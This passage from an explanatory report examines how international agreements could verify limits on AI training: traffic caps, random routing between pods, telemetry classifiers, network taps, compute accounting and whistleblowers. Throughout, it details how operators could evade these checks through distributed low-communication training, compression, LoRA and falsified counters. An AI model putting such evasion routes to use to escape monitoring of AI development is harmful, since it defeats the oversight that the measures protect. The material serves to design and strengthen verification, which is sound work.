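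The drafters chose 25 gigabits per second because it is slower than the connections in AI data centres but faster than almost any internet connection to a home or ordinary building. They assumed that training over anything slower would be impractical. The last part of the definition already covered distributed training over connections of any speed, but an inspector who found one small group of chips might not be able to prove that it belonged to a larger network.

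Rahman built a simulator to estimate what such a network could achieve. It assumes that the developer has about two years and that each node has at most the computing power of 16 H100s and an internet connection of 100 megabits per second, 250 times slower than the proposed threshold. The simulator calculates how many operations the chips would perform, then subtracts those wasted by distributing the training. Infrequent exchanges of updates waste 2–10% of the operations, and compression wastes about 1%. Averaging many copies of the model that have learned from different data usually wastes much more. In the largest networks of complete copies, it leaves only about 15–30% of the operations useful.

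The table gives the cheapest network for each target. Each node has limited memory, so large networks have to train models that are too small for the amount of computing they do. The last column corrects for this by giving the number of operations a single well-planned cluster would need to train an equally good model.

| Target in operations | Nodes | Hardware cost | Equivalent in a single cluster |
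|---|---|---|---|
| 10^24 | 2 | $1.6 million | 1.3 × 10^24 |
| 10^25 | 34 | $31 million | 6.4 × 10^24 |
| 3.8 × 10^25 (Llama 3, 405 billion parameters) | 625 | $441 million | 1.2 × 10^25 |
| 10^26 | 4,706 | $3.8 billion | 2.1 × 10^25 |

Rahman concludes that distributed training could exceed every existing or proposed threshold with clusters too small for registration. The upper rows are much better supported than the lower ones. Rahman extrapolated the main efficiency estimates from experiments with at most 16 billion parameters and 16 copies to models and networks many times larger. The simulator also assumes that the developer has enough fresh text and that all nodes finish on time. Even if the simulator is accurate, a developer who spent $3.8 billion to reach 10^26 operations would get a model worth only about a fifth of that.

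The cost also depends on bandwidth. Reaching 10^25 operations costs $31 million at 100 megabits per second, $119 million at 30 and $2.8 billion at 10. Ten megabits per second is 1.25 megabytes per second, close to the hard limit that Sarbakysh and Moskvin suggest. The high cost at that speed indirectly supports a cap of that size in a declared data centre, although pods there would be larger than Rahman's nodes. Rahman rejects bandwidth caps for hidden sites because governments can't realistically restrict everyone's internet connection to speeds that low.

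Monitoring internet traffic would not help much either. Each node in a training run of more than 10^25 operations needs less than 40 megabits per second, which is below the average upload speed of an American household. The traffic would be encrypted, and the operator could vary its timing or route it through other servers. The threshold of 25 gigabits per second therefore can't separate harmless chips from those in a secret training run, so enforcement has to concentrate on finding the chips.

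MIRI has added a memory limit to the proposed definition. Under the old definition, an owner could keep 50 older A100 chips unregistered because together they compute slightly more slowly than 16 H100s. But those A100s have 4,000 gigabytes of fast memory, more than three times as much as the H100s, and could hold a much larger model. Under the new definition, owners would also have to register any cluster with more than 1,280 gigabytes of fast memory. MIRI initially estimated that this would nearly double the cost of evasion. In a later paper, Rahman estimates the increase at about 50% for a training run of 10^25 operations, and finds that the developer would need about five times as many nodes to train an equally good model.

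More nodes mean more purchases, more buildings and more technicians who might report the operation. Rahman therefore recommends combining the memory limit with a register of chips and their locations, rewards for whistleblowers, short-notice inspections and financial investigations. These measures would work best against the large networks. A run of 10^24 operations, the limit in the proposed agreement, needs only two nodes, which a handful of people could operate. By Rahman's figures, a single node could complete about 80% of that run in two years with no network traffic. At that scale, enforcement depends mainly on whether governments can account for groups of chips as small as 16.

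## Small pods and random routing

In its 2026 traffic-shaping design, Lucid Computing proposes capping traffic at 125 megabytes (1 gigabit) per second for each pod of 72 chips. The cap alone would do little to stop DiLoCo, but the design adds two other restrictions. Each pod has only enough memory to serve the largest permitted model, and a router sends every request to a random pod. Lucid calculates that, with all three restrictions, training a model ten times the permitted size would take at least 350 times as long.

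### Too little memory for a larger model

Training a model takes much more memory than serving it. To serve a model, the chips hold its parameters and some working data. To train it, they also hold a gradient and several running averages for every parameter. Lucid assumes one byte per parameter for inference and eight for training. The training figure is generous to a cheating operator, since the usual training method needs about 16 bytes per parameter.

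In Lucid's example, a pod is a rack of 72 GB200 chips with 13.5 terabytes of fast memory. It serves a model with 6 trillion parameters, which take up 6 terabytes. Training a model with 60 trillion parameters would take 480 terabytes, which is the fast memory of 36 pods. If the operator also used the memory attached to the rack's ordinary processors, each pod would have 30.5 terabytes, and 16 pods would have enough memory.

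Even with DiLoCo, a pod could no longer work alone, because one copy of the model would fill at least 16 pods, which would have to exchange data throughout training. An operator could weaken this restriction by adding disks to the pods, so Lucid proposes that operators declare their storage and that inspectors check that it stays within a limit.

### Passing the work from pod to pod

The operator could still train the model using *pipeline parallelism*, which divides the model's layers into consecutive *stages* and gives each pod one stage. In the forward pass, each pod sends its intermediate results to a pod that holds the next stage. In the backward pass, gradients for those results travel the other way.

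*SWARM Parallelism* (2023) adapts the method to unreliable machines with slow connections. Several machines hold each stage, and any of them can take the next piece of work, so one failure doesn't stop the run. Sarbakysh and Moskvin mention SWARM as a way to reduce traffic but don't test it against their cap.

*Agora* describes a method, closely related to SWARM, that was used to train an 8.6-billion-parameter model split into seven stages. A coordinating program, which needs no GPU, sends a piece of work to a machine with the first stage, collects the result and forwards it to a machine with the second. The machines never send these results directly to each other, and they don't have to store anything between the forward and backward passes.

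Lucid's design forbids direct connections between pods, but that alone would not stop a system like this. The coordinating program could run on an ordinary server outside the pods and disguise each piece of work as a customer's request.

### What the random router adds

The router stops the coordinating program from choosing which pod receives the work. Pods accept data only from the router, which picks the recipient at random from a group of at least 100 pods. If one pod in 16 holds the right stage, the program must send each piece of work 16 times on average to reach one of them. Replies are unaffected because they go back to whoever sent the request.

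Lucid considers several ways around this. The program could put work for all 16 stages into every request, so that any pod could process part of it, but this would make each request 16 times as large. Relaying the work through other pods doesn't help either, because the router also chooses each new destination at random. Lucid presents this as a heuristic argument, not a proof.

The argument also assumes that a misdirected request uses up the receiving pod's traffic allowance in full. A real router would have to enforce that. If a pod could refuse an unwanted request after the first few bytes, the operator would keep most of the allowance that the request would otherwise use.

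A random router will also sometimes send new requests to a pod that is already overloaded, so Lucid suggests letting pods withdraw for about ten seconds. A cheating operator could then steer its traffic by withdrawing every pod except those with the right stage. Lucid would therefore limit how many pods can withdraw at once.

### How Lucid chose the cap

Lucid set the cap by estimating the most traffic a pod run honestly could need. At full capacity, the example pod processes about 450,000 tokens of customers' prompts per second. At four bytes per token, with a threefold allowance for encryption and formatting, that is 5–6 megabytes per second. Prompts with many images could raise it to 30–60 megabytes per second. Outgoing traffic is 1–2 megabytes per second for text, and about 10 megabytes per second for services that return long lists of numbers that represent a text's meaning.

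The cap of 125 megabytes per second, averaged over a minute, is at least twice the highest of these figures in each direction. Loading the 6-terabyte model at the cap would take about 13 hours.

### Calculating the slowdown

Lucid's formula for the slowdown of pipeline training is

I = t × 2(S − 1) × b ÷ (f × B)

where

- *I* is the slowdown, or how many times longer training takes than it would without the restrictions
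- *t* is the number of tokens per second that each pod could train on without them
- *S* is the number of stages
- *b* is the number of bytes sent for each token when it crosses from one stage to the next
- *f* is the share of pods that hold a given stage
- *B* is the cap, in bytes per second

With 16 stages there are 15 boundaries, and each token crosses every boundary twice, once in each direction. These 30 crossings are the term 2(S − 1). Lucid assumes that a token's intermediate results consist of 16,384 two-byte numbers, or about 32 kilobytes. Each token therefore generates about 1 megabyte of traffic between pods.

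Lucid estimates that without restrictions, a pod could train on 12,000 tokens per second, which would require about 12 gigabytes per second of network traffic. The cap allows 125 megabytes per second, but only a sixteenth of the data reaches a pod that can use it, leaving about 7.8 megabytes per second of useful traffic. Training would therefore be about 1,500 times slower.

The operator could reduce the slowdown by compressing the intermediate results. It could also use only the chips' own memory, but the model would then need 36 stages.

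| Stages | Cap alone | Cap and random routing | Both, with fourfold compression |
|---|---|---|---|
| 36 | 220 | 7,800 | 1,960 |
| 16 | 94 | 1,500 | 370 |

Random routing therefore multiplies the slowdown by roughly the number of stages. The memory limit matters even more, because without it the operator would not have to split the model at all. Less memory per pod means both more boundaries to cross and a smaller chance that a request reaches the right stage, so halving a pod's memory makes training about four times slower.

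Ordinary training, which exchanges gradients at every step, would be slower still. Lucid calculates that these exchanges would slow the run by a factor of about 2,900 even without random routing.

Scher and Thiergart, unlike Lucid, recommend a separate, tighter cap on outgoing traffic, which would slow the pipeline regardless of routing. For pods that serve only text, an outgoing cap of 4 megabytes per second would be twice what Lucid says they need. In a 16-stage pipeline, this cap alone would slow training by a factor of about 2,900, more than the proposed cap and random routing combined.

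### Who decides which pods share a router

Random routing works only if the pods behind each router hold different stages. An operator who could choose which pods share a router would put all the pods with the first stage behind one router, all those with the second behind another, and so on. Any pod chosen at random behind the right router would then hold the right stage, so the slowdown would fall to what the cap alone causes, or to about 25 with fourfold compression.

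Lucid therefore proposes that auditors choose at random which pods share a router and change the groups periodically. After a change, the operator could restore its own arrangement only by loading new data into the pods. Each pod would need 14–30 terabytes, which would take 30–70 hours to load under the cap.

Lucid expects even weekly changes to be a large burden on the operator, but they would still leave roughly 100–140 hours each week to train without the penalty from random routing. Daily changes would be much more effective, because the operator could never finish moving the data before the next change.

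An honest company with one model would lose little from daily changes, since all its pods hold the same data. A company that serves several models would need a separate group of pods for each, and moving a pod to another group could require 13 hours of loading. A cheating company could also use separate groups as cover, by declaring 16 models and loading one stage of its secret model into each group. To rule this out, auditors would have to check what the pods contain, which Lucid's design otherwise avoids.

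### Better compression

Lucid's estimated slowdown of at least 350 also depends on how far an operator can compress the traffic between stages. Lucid allows for fourfold compression, based on experiments that fine-tuned models of up to 1.5 billion parameters. It calls similar compression unproven for pre-training a frontier model. Lucid calculates that the slowdown would fall to about 140 if eightfold compression worked and the model had unusually small intermediate results.

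Researchers have already reported much stronger compression on small models. The outputs that stages pass to each other are harder to compress than the updates in DiLoCo, because an error in one stage's output affects every later stage. In *Subspace Networks*, Ramasinghe, Ajanthan and colleagues (2025) restricted parts of the model so that its intermediate results could be reconstructed from far fewer numbers. They report up to 100-fold compression without slowing learning, and trained an 8-billion-parameter model divided between four regions. *Incentivised Orchestrated Training Architecture (IOTA)* (2025) reports 128-fold compression early in the training of a 1.5-billion-parameter model.

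*ResBM* (Aboudib, Lopez Portillo and colleagues, 2026) added small layers at each boundary that compress 4,096 numbers to 32 before sending and expand them again on arrival. These layers are trained along with the rest of the model. Over links of 80 megabits per second, a 2-billion-parameter model trained on 609 tokens per second without compression and 6,800–7,800 with 128-fold compression. The compressed speed was about the same as over a link 125 times faster.

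After 26 billion tokens, the compressed model predicted text as well as an uncompressed one. However, Aboudib and colleagues trained the compressed model with a newer update method, which also made uncompressed models learn faster in their tests, so the comparison probably understates how much compression worsened the model's predictions.

*Agora* provides the longest test. Its model trained on 500 billion tokens with roughly 100-fold compression. Training was 63% as efficient as on a centralised system, and the model learned only slightly less well. At 100-fold compression, Lucid's formula gives a slowdown of about 15 times with random routing and roughly none without it.

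The table shows how this could affect the data centre in the earlier example. If its 32,000 chips were GB200s, they would form about 440 pods. Lucid estimates that without restrictions they could train the 60-trillion-parameter model in three months, using about 10^27 operations.

| Assumptions | Slowdown | Training time |
|---|---|---|
| Random routing, no compression | 1,500 | 375 years |
| Random routing, fourfold compression | 370 | 93 years |
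| Operator chooses the groups, fourfold compression | 25 | 6 years |
| Random routing, 100-fold compression | 15 | 4 years |
| Operator chooses the groups, 100-fold compression | 1 | 3 months |

The last two rows are speculative, because a 60-trillion-parameter model would be about 7,000 times larger than the one in *Agora*. The real slowdowns would also be higher, since the formula leaves out delays, failures and the traffic needed to synchronize pods with the same stage. Lucid omitted them to keep its estimates conservative, but they would matter more once compression had removed most of the other traffic.

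On the other hand, larger models may be easier to compress. Agora's developers needed to send 40 of every 2,048 numbers for a 1-billion-parameter model, but only about 51 of every 5,120 for the larger one. They do not claim that two examples establish a trend. Computing also grows faster than traffic as a model gets wider. *Learned Subspace Compression for Communication-Efficient Pipeline Parallelism* (2026) calls this the square-cube law and traces it to SWARM. Lucid is therefore too confident in its estimate of at least 350. It allows for only fourfold compression, far less than researchers have achieved on small models, and nobody knows how much compression a frontier model would tolerate.

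### Models that the design does not stop

Lucid intends the design to prevent training of models much larger than those the pods are allowed to serve. The protection weakens quickly as the difference in size shrinks. For a model twice the permitted size, the formula gives a slowdown of about 300 times without compression and 75 times with fourfold compression, if the intermediate results stay the same size.

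A smaller model may fit inside one pod. At eight bytes per parameter, a pod's 30.5 terabytes can hold about 3.8 trillion parameters, ignoring the other data that training has to store. At the speed Lucid assumes, one pod could perform 10^24 operations in about 40 days. The agreement that Scher and colleagues propose would limit a whole training run to that number of operations.

Lucid acknowledges that the design does not address training inside a pod, including fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, and would leave that to recomputation. It says the router and the cap would prevent such runs from using several pods efficiently, but this is doubtful for DiLoCo. If every pod holds a complete copy of the model, a server outside could average the pods' updates and send them all the same result. Random routing would do little to hinder this, because any pod that received the data could use it.

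The cap would also add little for a model the size of DeepSeek-R1. Twenty pods, as many as participated in each Covenant-72B exchange, could together perform 10^26 operations in about 200 days at full speed. The design would therefore suit an agreement that limits model size better than one that limits training compute.

### What operators would give up

Lucid's design requires each pod to only answer requests. A model could not search the web or run code from inside the pod. Instead, it would describe the task in its answer, and a program outside the pod would carry it out and send the result back as a new request. Lucid expects most companies to need only modest changes to their software to do this.

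Losing session memory could be a bigger problem. When a chip processes a conversation, it stores intermediate results so that it doesn't have to process everything again before the next answer. *Why LLM Inference Needs a New Kind of Router* (Deshpande, Dhillon and colleagues, 2026) explains that the availability of these results often determines whether a request is answered quickly or is delayed by seconds of repeated work. Operators therefore try to send each follow-up to the pod that handled the previous request. A random router would usually send it to a different pod, which would have to process the whole conversation from the beginning.

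The effect is largest for long conversations. llm-d, a software project for serving language models, tests its routing on coding conversations that begin with an average of about 55,000 tokens of instructions and continue for 2 to 20 turns. Over ten turns, random routing could make the pods process those instructions ten times instead of once. At 450,000 tokens per second, a pod could handle only about eight such requests a second. Lucid allowed for the repeated text when it chose the cap, but not for the lost computing time. It says the effect on performance needs more research.

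The pods would also be unsuitable for much of a developer's other work, because engineers could not fine-tune models there, install programs as needed or debug them interactively. A company still allowed to do this work would need other chips, which the verifier would have to monitor in another way.

In return, the company would not have to show the verifier its model weights or its customers' requests. The router and the traffic limiter could use standard network parts. If neither side trusted the other's limiter, they could each supply one and connect the two in series. The pods would still need the physical inspections that any traffic cap requires.

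### An untested calculation

All of Lucid's slowdown figures come from modelling. When Lucid published the design, it had not built the system or had anyone try to defeat it. No later prototype or independent review appears to be public. Lucid also has a commercial interest in verification. According to Nexithon Technologies' *Lucid Computing's $13M Bet* (2026), the company closed a $13 million funding round on 4 November 2026 to develop technology to prove where AI models run.

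The technical appendix, which Lucid produced with an AI research tool, contains some inconsistencies. The main text gives a minimum slowdown of 350, but the appendix's summary gives only 100. The appendix also treats about 2 megabytes per token of DiLoCo traffic as negligible, although its own formula gives only about 1 megabyte for the pipeline with 16 stages. Neither problem changes the results of the formula, which anyone can check by hand. The assumptions about compression and routing are much less certain than the arithmetic.

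Lucid Computing plans to include a traffic limiter and random routing in its adversarial tests, on two servers with eight H100 chips each. A team will try to defeat both measures without showing Lucid its plan in advance. The tests could show whether an operator can get around the limiter or influence the router. But they could not confirm the penalty that Lucid calculates for groups of 100 pods, because with only two servers a random choice would reach the right one half the time.

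## How a traffic cap works alongside the other methods

Lucid's design hinders training across pods and relies on recomputation to check for training inside a pod. Sarbakysh and Moskvin also treat their cap as one method among several, and say it does not interfere with chip reports or telemetry. That is mostly right, but it only means the methods can run together. A good combination also has to cover what each method misses alone, and some kinds of training escape several methods at once.

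### The six layers of verification

Baker and colleagues break verification into four tasks. The verifier has to establish that the operator's declared work took place as described, that this work follows the rules, that known data centres did nothing else, and that there are no hidden data centres. A *layer*, as they use the word, is a set of similar methods that can complete all four tasks without help from the other layers. They identify six:

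1. *Security features in AI chips.* Signed chip reports belong here.
2. *Network taps.* This layer also includes flexHEG's guarantee processor, which examines data on its way to and from the chip.
3. *Analog sensors.* Current probes and power meters show how heavily the operator used the chips, and recomputation tests whether the declared work was real.
4. *Whistleblower programmes.*
5. *Interviews with staff.*
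6. *National intelligence.*

Traffic caps and telemetry classifiers are not on the list. Baker and colleagues count workload classification among 15 supplementary methods because it is too coarse to complete any of the four tasks.

Baker and colleagues make an exception for agreements that restrict only the development of models. The verifier can then find out which chips did development work and confine the detailed checks to those. They suggest doing this through classification by cloud providers or through Fixed Sets, the isolated groups of chips from which the traffic cap developed. For example, if nine tenths of a data centre's chips are under a cap that makes large training runs impractical, the verifier can concentrate its most intrusive checks on the remaining tenth.

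| Method | What it reads | What it catches or prevents | What it misses | What the verifier learns | How soon |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Signed chip reports | Chip identity and firmware, later perhaps operation counts | Substituted firmware, false counts | Whether operations were training | Which chips and software are in use | Firmware checks now on newer NVIDIA chips, signed counts in several years |
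| Telemetry classifier | Nine readings a second | Training, including inside a pod | New disguises, falsified readings | How busy each chip is | Now, against dishonest customers |
| Current probe | Current drawn by the chip | Training, including inside a pod | New disguises | Patterns of activity, perhaps details of the model | Laboratory tests only |
| Taps and recomputation | Requests, answers and other traffic | False declarations, a secret model leaving the building | Work whose results stay inside | Whether samples match, if the re-run is confidential | Pilot under construction |
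| Traffic cap | Amount of data crossing a boundary | Ordinary training across pods | Training inside a pod, probably LoRA and reinforcement learning | Traffic volumes | Software in weeks, a physical switch in under two years |
| Small pods and random routing | Amount of data and where it goes | Training of much larger models across pods | Training inside a pod, models that fit in one pod | Traffic volumes and the grouping of pods | No prototype |
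| Whistleblowers and interviews | What employees know | Any violation, including hidden sites | Small, loyal teams | Answers to agreed questions | Soon |

### Which data fits under the cap

Sarbakysh and Moskvin did not test their claim that a cap leaves other methods undisturbed, but arithmetic supports it for the chip's counters. The telemetry classifier uses nine readings a second from each chip. At eight bytes per reading, a pod of 72 chips produces

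9 × 8 × 72 = 5,184 bytes per second

or about 5 kilobytes, which is half a percent of a cap of 1 megabyte per second. Time stamps, formatting and signatures could make the reports ten times larger and they would still take up only about 5%. The margin is thinner under the cap of 125 kilobytes per second that Scher and Thiergart suggested for 128 chips. Reports of that larger size would use about 92 kilobytes per second, and answers to customers need another 17.

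Raw recordings from current probes at ten million readings a second would exceed even Lucid's cap of 125 megabytes per second. At two bytes per reading, each chip would produce 20 megabytes per second and the pod would produce 1.44 gigabytes per second, over 11 times the cap. At 38,000 readings a second, which Gargiulo and Kulp found nearly as accurate, the pod would produce about 5.5 megabytes per second. This would fit under Lucid's cap but not under a cap of 1 megabyte per second.

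A device beside the pod could analyse the recordings and send only the results. Gargiulo and Kulp's classifier uses 30 numbers for every five seconds of recording, so the whole pod would need to send less than 2 kilobytes per second. But both sides would have to trust the device. The probes do not need the chips' network, so they could also have their own line to the verifier. Baker and colleagues would rather keep such sensors off any outside network and have inspectors read the stored data on site, under the operator's supervision, as nuclear inspectors do. Storing one pod's recordings at the slower rate would take about 470 gigabytes a day.

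A traffic cap can also disrupt timed tests. They produce little data, but a reply may have to wait behind customers' answers. At 1 megabyte per second, a queue of 100 kilobytes delays a reply by 100 milliseconds, which in a location check would add 10,000 kilometres to the chip's greatest possible distance. A queue of 350 kilobytes would cause about the same delay that Monfared and colleagues measured when an operator had moved test data out of the chip's memory. Queues could therefore make an honest operator fail the test and give a dishonest one an excuse for failing. To prevent this, the limiter would have to send the verifier's messages ahead of all others.

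A traffic cap would make one test that Baker and colleagues propose impractical. In this test, a network tap would upload enough data to fill the chips' memory, then check that the chips could return it, which would show that they had no room for an undeclared model. Filling the 13.5 terabytes of fast memory in Lucid's example pod would take 30 hours at 125 megabytes per second, and the pod could not serve customers normally during that time.

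### Why a cap helps network taps

Without a cap, a tap inside a data centre can keep only a small sample. Baker and colleagues estimate that the full traffic would fill a one-terabyte drive in somewhere between a tenth of a second and ten seconds. Under a cap of 125 megabytes per second, the same drive lasts more than two hours, and a pod can send at most

125 × 10^6 × 86,400 ≈ 1.08 × 10^13 bytes

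or 10.8 terabytes a day, with the same limit on incoming data. That is little enough to store in full. An operator could no longer hope that a secret exchange between pods would fall outside the sample.

The cap and the tap also depend on the same physical checks of a pod's boundary, so one inspection could serve both.

Confidential computing obstructs a tap but not a limiter, which only needs to measure the amount of data. Pods that handle especially sensitive requests could therefore keep their encryption and stay under a cap, although the verifier could not check their answers.

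### How a cap could affect accuracy

A traffic cap could make training look different from the examples a classifier learned from. Neither Rahman and Tajdari nor Gargiulo and Kulp trained a model across several servers, so their results do not show how well a classifier recognises training slowed by a cap.

The effect probably depends on how the operator trains. In the earlier example with a 671-billion-parameter model, compressed updates and a cap of 1 megabyte per second, each pod trains for 83 minutes and needs five hours to send its update. The readings should resemble ordinary training during those 83 minutes. The operator could serve customers for the rest of the time, so the classifier would find training in about 28% of windows. That is far above the false-positive rate of about 3%, so a verifier who watched for a day would have a good chance of noticing the training.

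Pipeline training could be much harder to recognise. If Lucid's restrictions slow it by a factor of 370, a chip spends less than a tenth of a second on it in every 30-second window. Telemetry that takes one reading a second could easily miss this and record only the chip's other work. Training this slow would be of little use to the operator, but better compression might reduce the slowdown to a factor of 15. Each window would then contain about two seconds of training, in small pieces.

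A cap might also make a meter for the whole building less useful. Kimpson and colleagues' method detects a rhythm that all the chips share, but the rhythms of separate pods could drift apart if the operator switched to DiLoCo to get around a cap. The verifier would then have to detect many small cycles instead of one large one.

Random routing also changes honest work by making pods spend more of their time reading prompts. This could increase false flags because reading prompts resembles training. Before relying on any of these classifiers, a verifier would need new examples of honest and dishonest work, recorded with the cap and router in place. The verifier could also give the classifier the pod's network traffic as an additional input. Baker and colleagues suggest comparing patterns of power use and traffic with those expected from the declared work.

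### Accounting for the chips' time

Baker and colleagues would use *compute accounting* to connect the sensors with recomputation. The verifier measures how many hours the chips were active and compares this with the time that the declared work should have taken:

chip-hours accounted for = declared operations ÷ (peak operations per hour × utilisation)

Suppose a company runs 32,000 H100 chips for a day, or 768,000 chip-hours, and declares that it processed a trillion tokens with Meta's 405-billion-parameter model. That work takes about 8.1 × 10^23 operations. At 40% utilisation, an H100 performs 1.44 × 10^18 operations an hour, so the declared work accounts for about 563,000 chip-hours and leaves 27% of the time unexplained. At 30% utilisation, it accounts for 750,000 chip-hours and leaves 2% unexplained.

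The result therefore depends on utilisation, which the verifier can only estimate. Baker and colleagues note that it ranges from below 1% to around 90%, depending on the work, hardware and software. A company that achieved 40% but convinced the verifier that it achieved 30% could hide a quarter of its capacity. To prevent this, Baker and colleagues suggest that the verifier assume efficient use and, if necessary, help honest operators reach it.

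A cap makes such an error less dangerous. If the company pooled the hidden 27% of its chips' time, it could complete a run of 10^24 operations in about three and a half days. If the cap confined each run to a pod of 128 chips, the run would take about 2.3 years using the same share of one pod's time. With the cap but no accounting, the company could devote the whole pod to training and finish in seven and a half months. The two methods together therefore slow the run much more than either does alone, provided that the cap is low enough to stop low-communication training.

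The company could also exaggerate how much work its declared answers required. Baker and colleagues describe operators who count the same job twice, pad the code with operations the chips never perform, or declare answers that a smaller computation could have predicted. Recomputation would still produce matching answers, so the researchers suggest looking for duplicates, inspecting the code and comparing the model's intermediate results as well as its answers.

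Sending out those intermediate results would conflict with the cap. Lucid assumes 32 kilobytes per token for a very large model, so a pod processing 450,000 tokens a second would have to send almost 15 gigabytes per second for just one layer. The verifier would have to check only a sample, such as one token in a thousand, or re-run the work inside the pod.

### Blind spots that several methods share

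Two methods that each miss one violation in ten might seem to miss only one in a hundred together. This is correct only if their failures are independent. In general,

P(both miss) = P(A misses) × P(B misses, given that A does)

Suppose an operator carries out 100 secret training runs, 80 of which change all of a model's parameters and 20 of which use LoRA. A classifier misses one of the 80 and 10 of the 20, or 11 in total. A traffic alert misses two of the 80 and all of the 20, or 22 in total. If the failures were independent, about 2.4% of the runs would escape both methods (0.11 × 0.22). But the alert also misses all 10 of the LoRA runs that the classifier missed, so at least 10% escape both. An operator who knew this would use LoRA every time, and half of its runs would escape both.

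The numbers are invented, but the two methods may in fact miss the same kind of training. LoRA may stay under a traffic cap, and the disguise that Gargiulo and Kulp's classifier detected least often was also based on LoRA. A verifier with a traffic cap would therefore gain more by improving detection of LoRA than of ordinary training, which the cap already obstructs.

Reinforcement learning may also escape both a cap and telemetry. If the operator keeps the generated text inside the pod, a tap at the boundary cannot record it. Compute accounting could still show that the declared work would not have taken all of the pod's time.

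A single problem can defeat more than one of these methods. The software version of the cap and NVIDIA's ordinary counters both depend on the operator's servers, so an operator who can falsify one can probably falsify both. A hidden cable between pods would bypass both the limiter and the tap. A flaw in a manufacturer's security hardware could affect every chip that signs reports. Baker and colleagues cite Intel's count of 55 vulnerabilities found in 2024 in its own and AMD's technologies for confidential computing and roots of trust. If the chip manufacturer also supplied the limiter, the limiter and the chip reports could fail for the same reason.

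Using several methods together can also help the verifier, because each additional method an operator has to defeat adds people who could report the violation. To defeat a technical check, the operator may need engineers to tamper with hardware, managers to approve it and staff to keep quiet. Baker and colleagues count 529 named contributors to Meta's Llama 3 and 1,254 to Google's Gemini, though a secret project could use fewer people and choose them more carefully. They also warn that this protection will weaken as AI systems take over more of the engineering.

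### Building the system in stages

The company in the earlier example has 32,000 H100 chips, which would form 250 pods of 128 chips each. It could not install every method at once and would not need to.

As a first step, the company could install software within weeks to limit traffic between pods and collect readings from the chips' counters. This would expose or obstruct customers who secretly train on rented chips, because they cannot change the provider's readings. It could also reveal a team inside the company that was breaking its rules. It would not rule out any cheating by the company itself.

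The software would still be useful for choosing a cap. The company could begin with alerts and impose a hard limit once it knows how much traffic its services need. A whistleblower programme could start at the same time. Baker and colleagues suggest that employees regularly visit an office that the verifier controls, with every visit lasting the same length of time, so that their employer cannot tell who reported something.

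**The company would next install secured devices.** It would put a sealed limiter at the boundary of each pod and let inspectors check the cables. This would take 250 limiters, while putting a current probe on every chip would take 32,000 probes. Baker and colleagues point out that the verifier could use far fewer sensors if it accepted larger errors. One probe per eight-chip server would reduce the number to 4,000, though nobody has shown that the published classifiers work on eight chips at once.

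Signed readings would be harder to obtain. NVIDIA's monitoring service does not offer attestation on H100s, and replacing all of them would cost almost a billion dollars at $30,000 per chip, the price Baker and colleagues use. The company would probably rely on external sensors until it bought new chips for other reasons. Each side would also want assurance that it could trust the other's equipment. Baker and colleagues recommend using simple, published designs and taking apart a random sample of the devices.

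With these devices in place, the company could no longer hide ordinary training across pods by falsifying a traffic report, and the probes would make open training inside a pod risky. The company might still get away with low-communication training if the cap was too high, or with LoRA and reinforcement learning inside a pod. It could also lie about which model was answering customers.

Recomputation would address that last possibility, using taps at the pod boundaries and a trusted cluster. Under a cap of 1 megabyte per second per pod, all 250 pods together could send at most 21.6 terabytes a day, so the company could afford to store all the traffic. The cluster would re-run a sample of the recorded work. The company would then run a high risk of discovery if it secretly replaced the declared model for many customers or hid a large undeclared model in the answers it sent them. The verifier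 would also compare the declared work with the chips' active hours, which would reveal large amounts of unexplained computing time.

This stage depends on the most unfinished research. The open problems that Baker and colleagues list include how to build a cluster that both sides can secure and how to recognise fabricated training records. In the meantime, they would have the verifier respond to an anomaly by first asking for an explanation, then investigating the suspicious chips more closely, and demanding a pause only in extreme cases. The verifier could therefore use the cheaper methods to decide where to apply the expensive ones.

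### Hidden sites and the purpose of inference

Even the complete system would not reveal a second data centre elsewhere. To find one, Baker and colleagues propose tracking random samples of chips from the factory until they are destroyed. They also suggest that inspectors check declared data centres for hidden rooms during construction, as inspectors do at nuclear facilities. The only technical method they propose that would work at an undiscovered site is a tamper-proof chip or server that blocks forbidden work, but no version that states could rely on exists yet.

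The verifier would also know little about what the permitted inference was for. It can recompute an answer to confirm that the declared model produced it, but this doesn't show whether the company was helping customers or designing its next model.

*Beyond Training*, published in September 2026, examines 20 ways to control inference itself, from token counts and output filters to cryptographic proofs. Fifteen rely on technology that AI companies already use commercially. The paper rates how well each would work against developers, companies that run models, users and people who modify models, at three levels of resources. It rates thirteen as adequate against a user with few resources, but none as adequate against a state that runs the models itself.

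Such a state can use its own servers, outside the platforms that keep the records and apply the filters. Three controls offer partial protection against it:

- proof from the hardware that a model ran in a protected area
- signatures on an AI system's calls to other programs
- limits on how quickly customers can send requests

Request limits offer doubtful protection when a state uses a model only internally, because the state can set its own limits. The paper estimates that hardware proofs will take two to three years to become available for inference services, and that certificates tying each answer to a particular model and input will take five to ten. One author assigned the ratings. A second person independently rated seven of the controls and gave five of them the same rating.

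Lucid's pods could make some research by AI systems easier to observe, because every instruction to run an experiment would have to cross the pod's boundary, where a tap could record it. But somebody would have to examine the content of those instructions to decide whether the research was forbidden, and that content could include customers' secrets. Baker and colleagues suggest that AI auditors might eventually examine it and report only a verdict, since their memory can be wiped afterwards. The parties would still have to agree on which research the auditors should look for.
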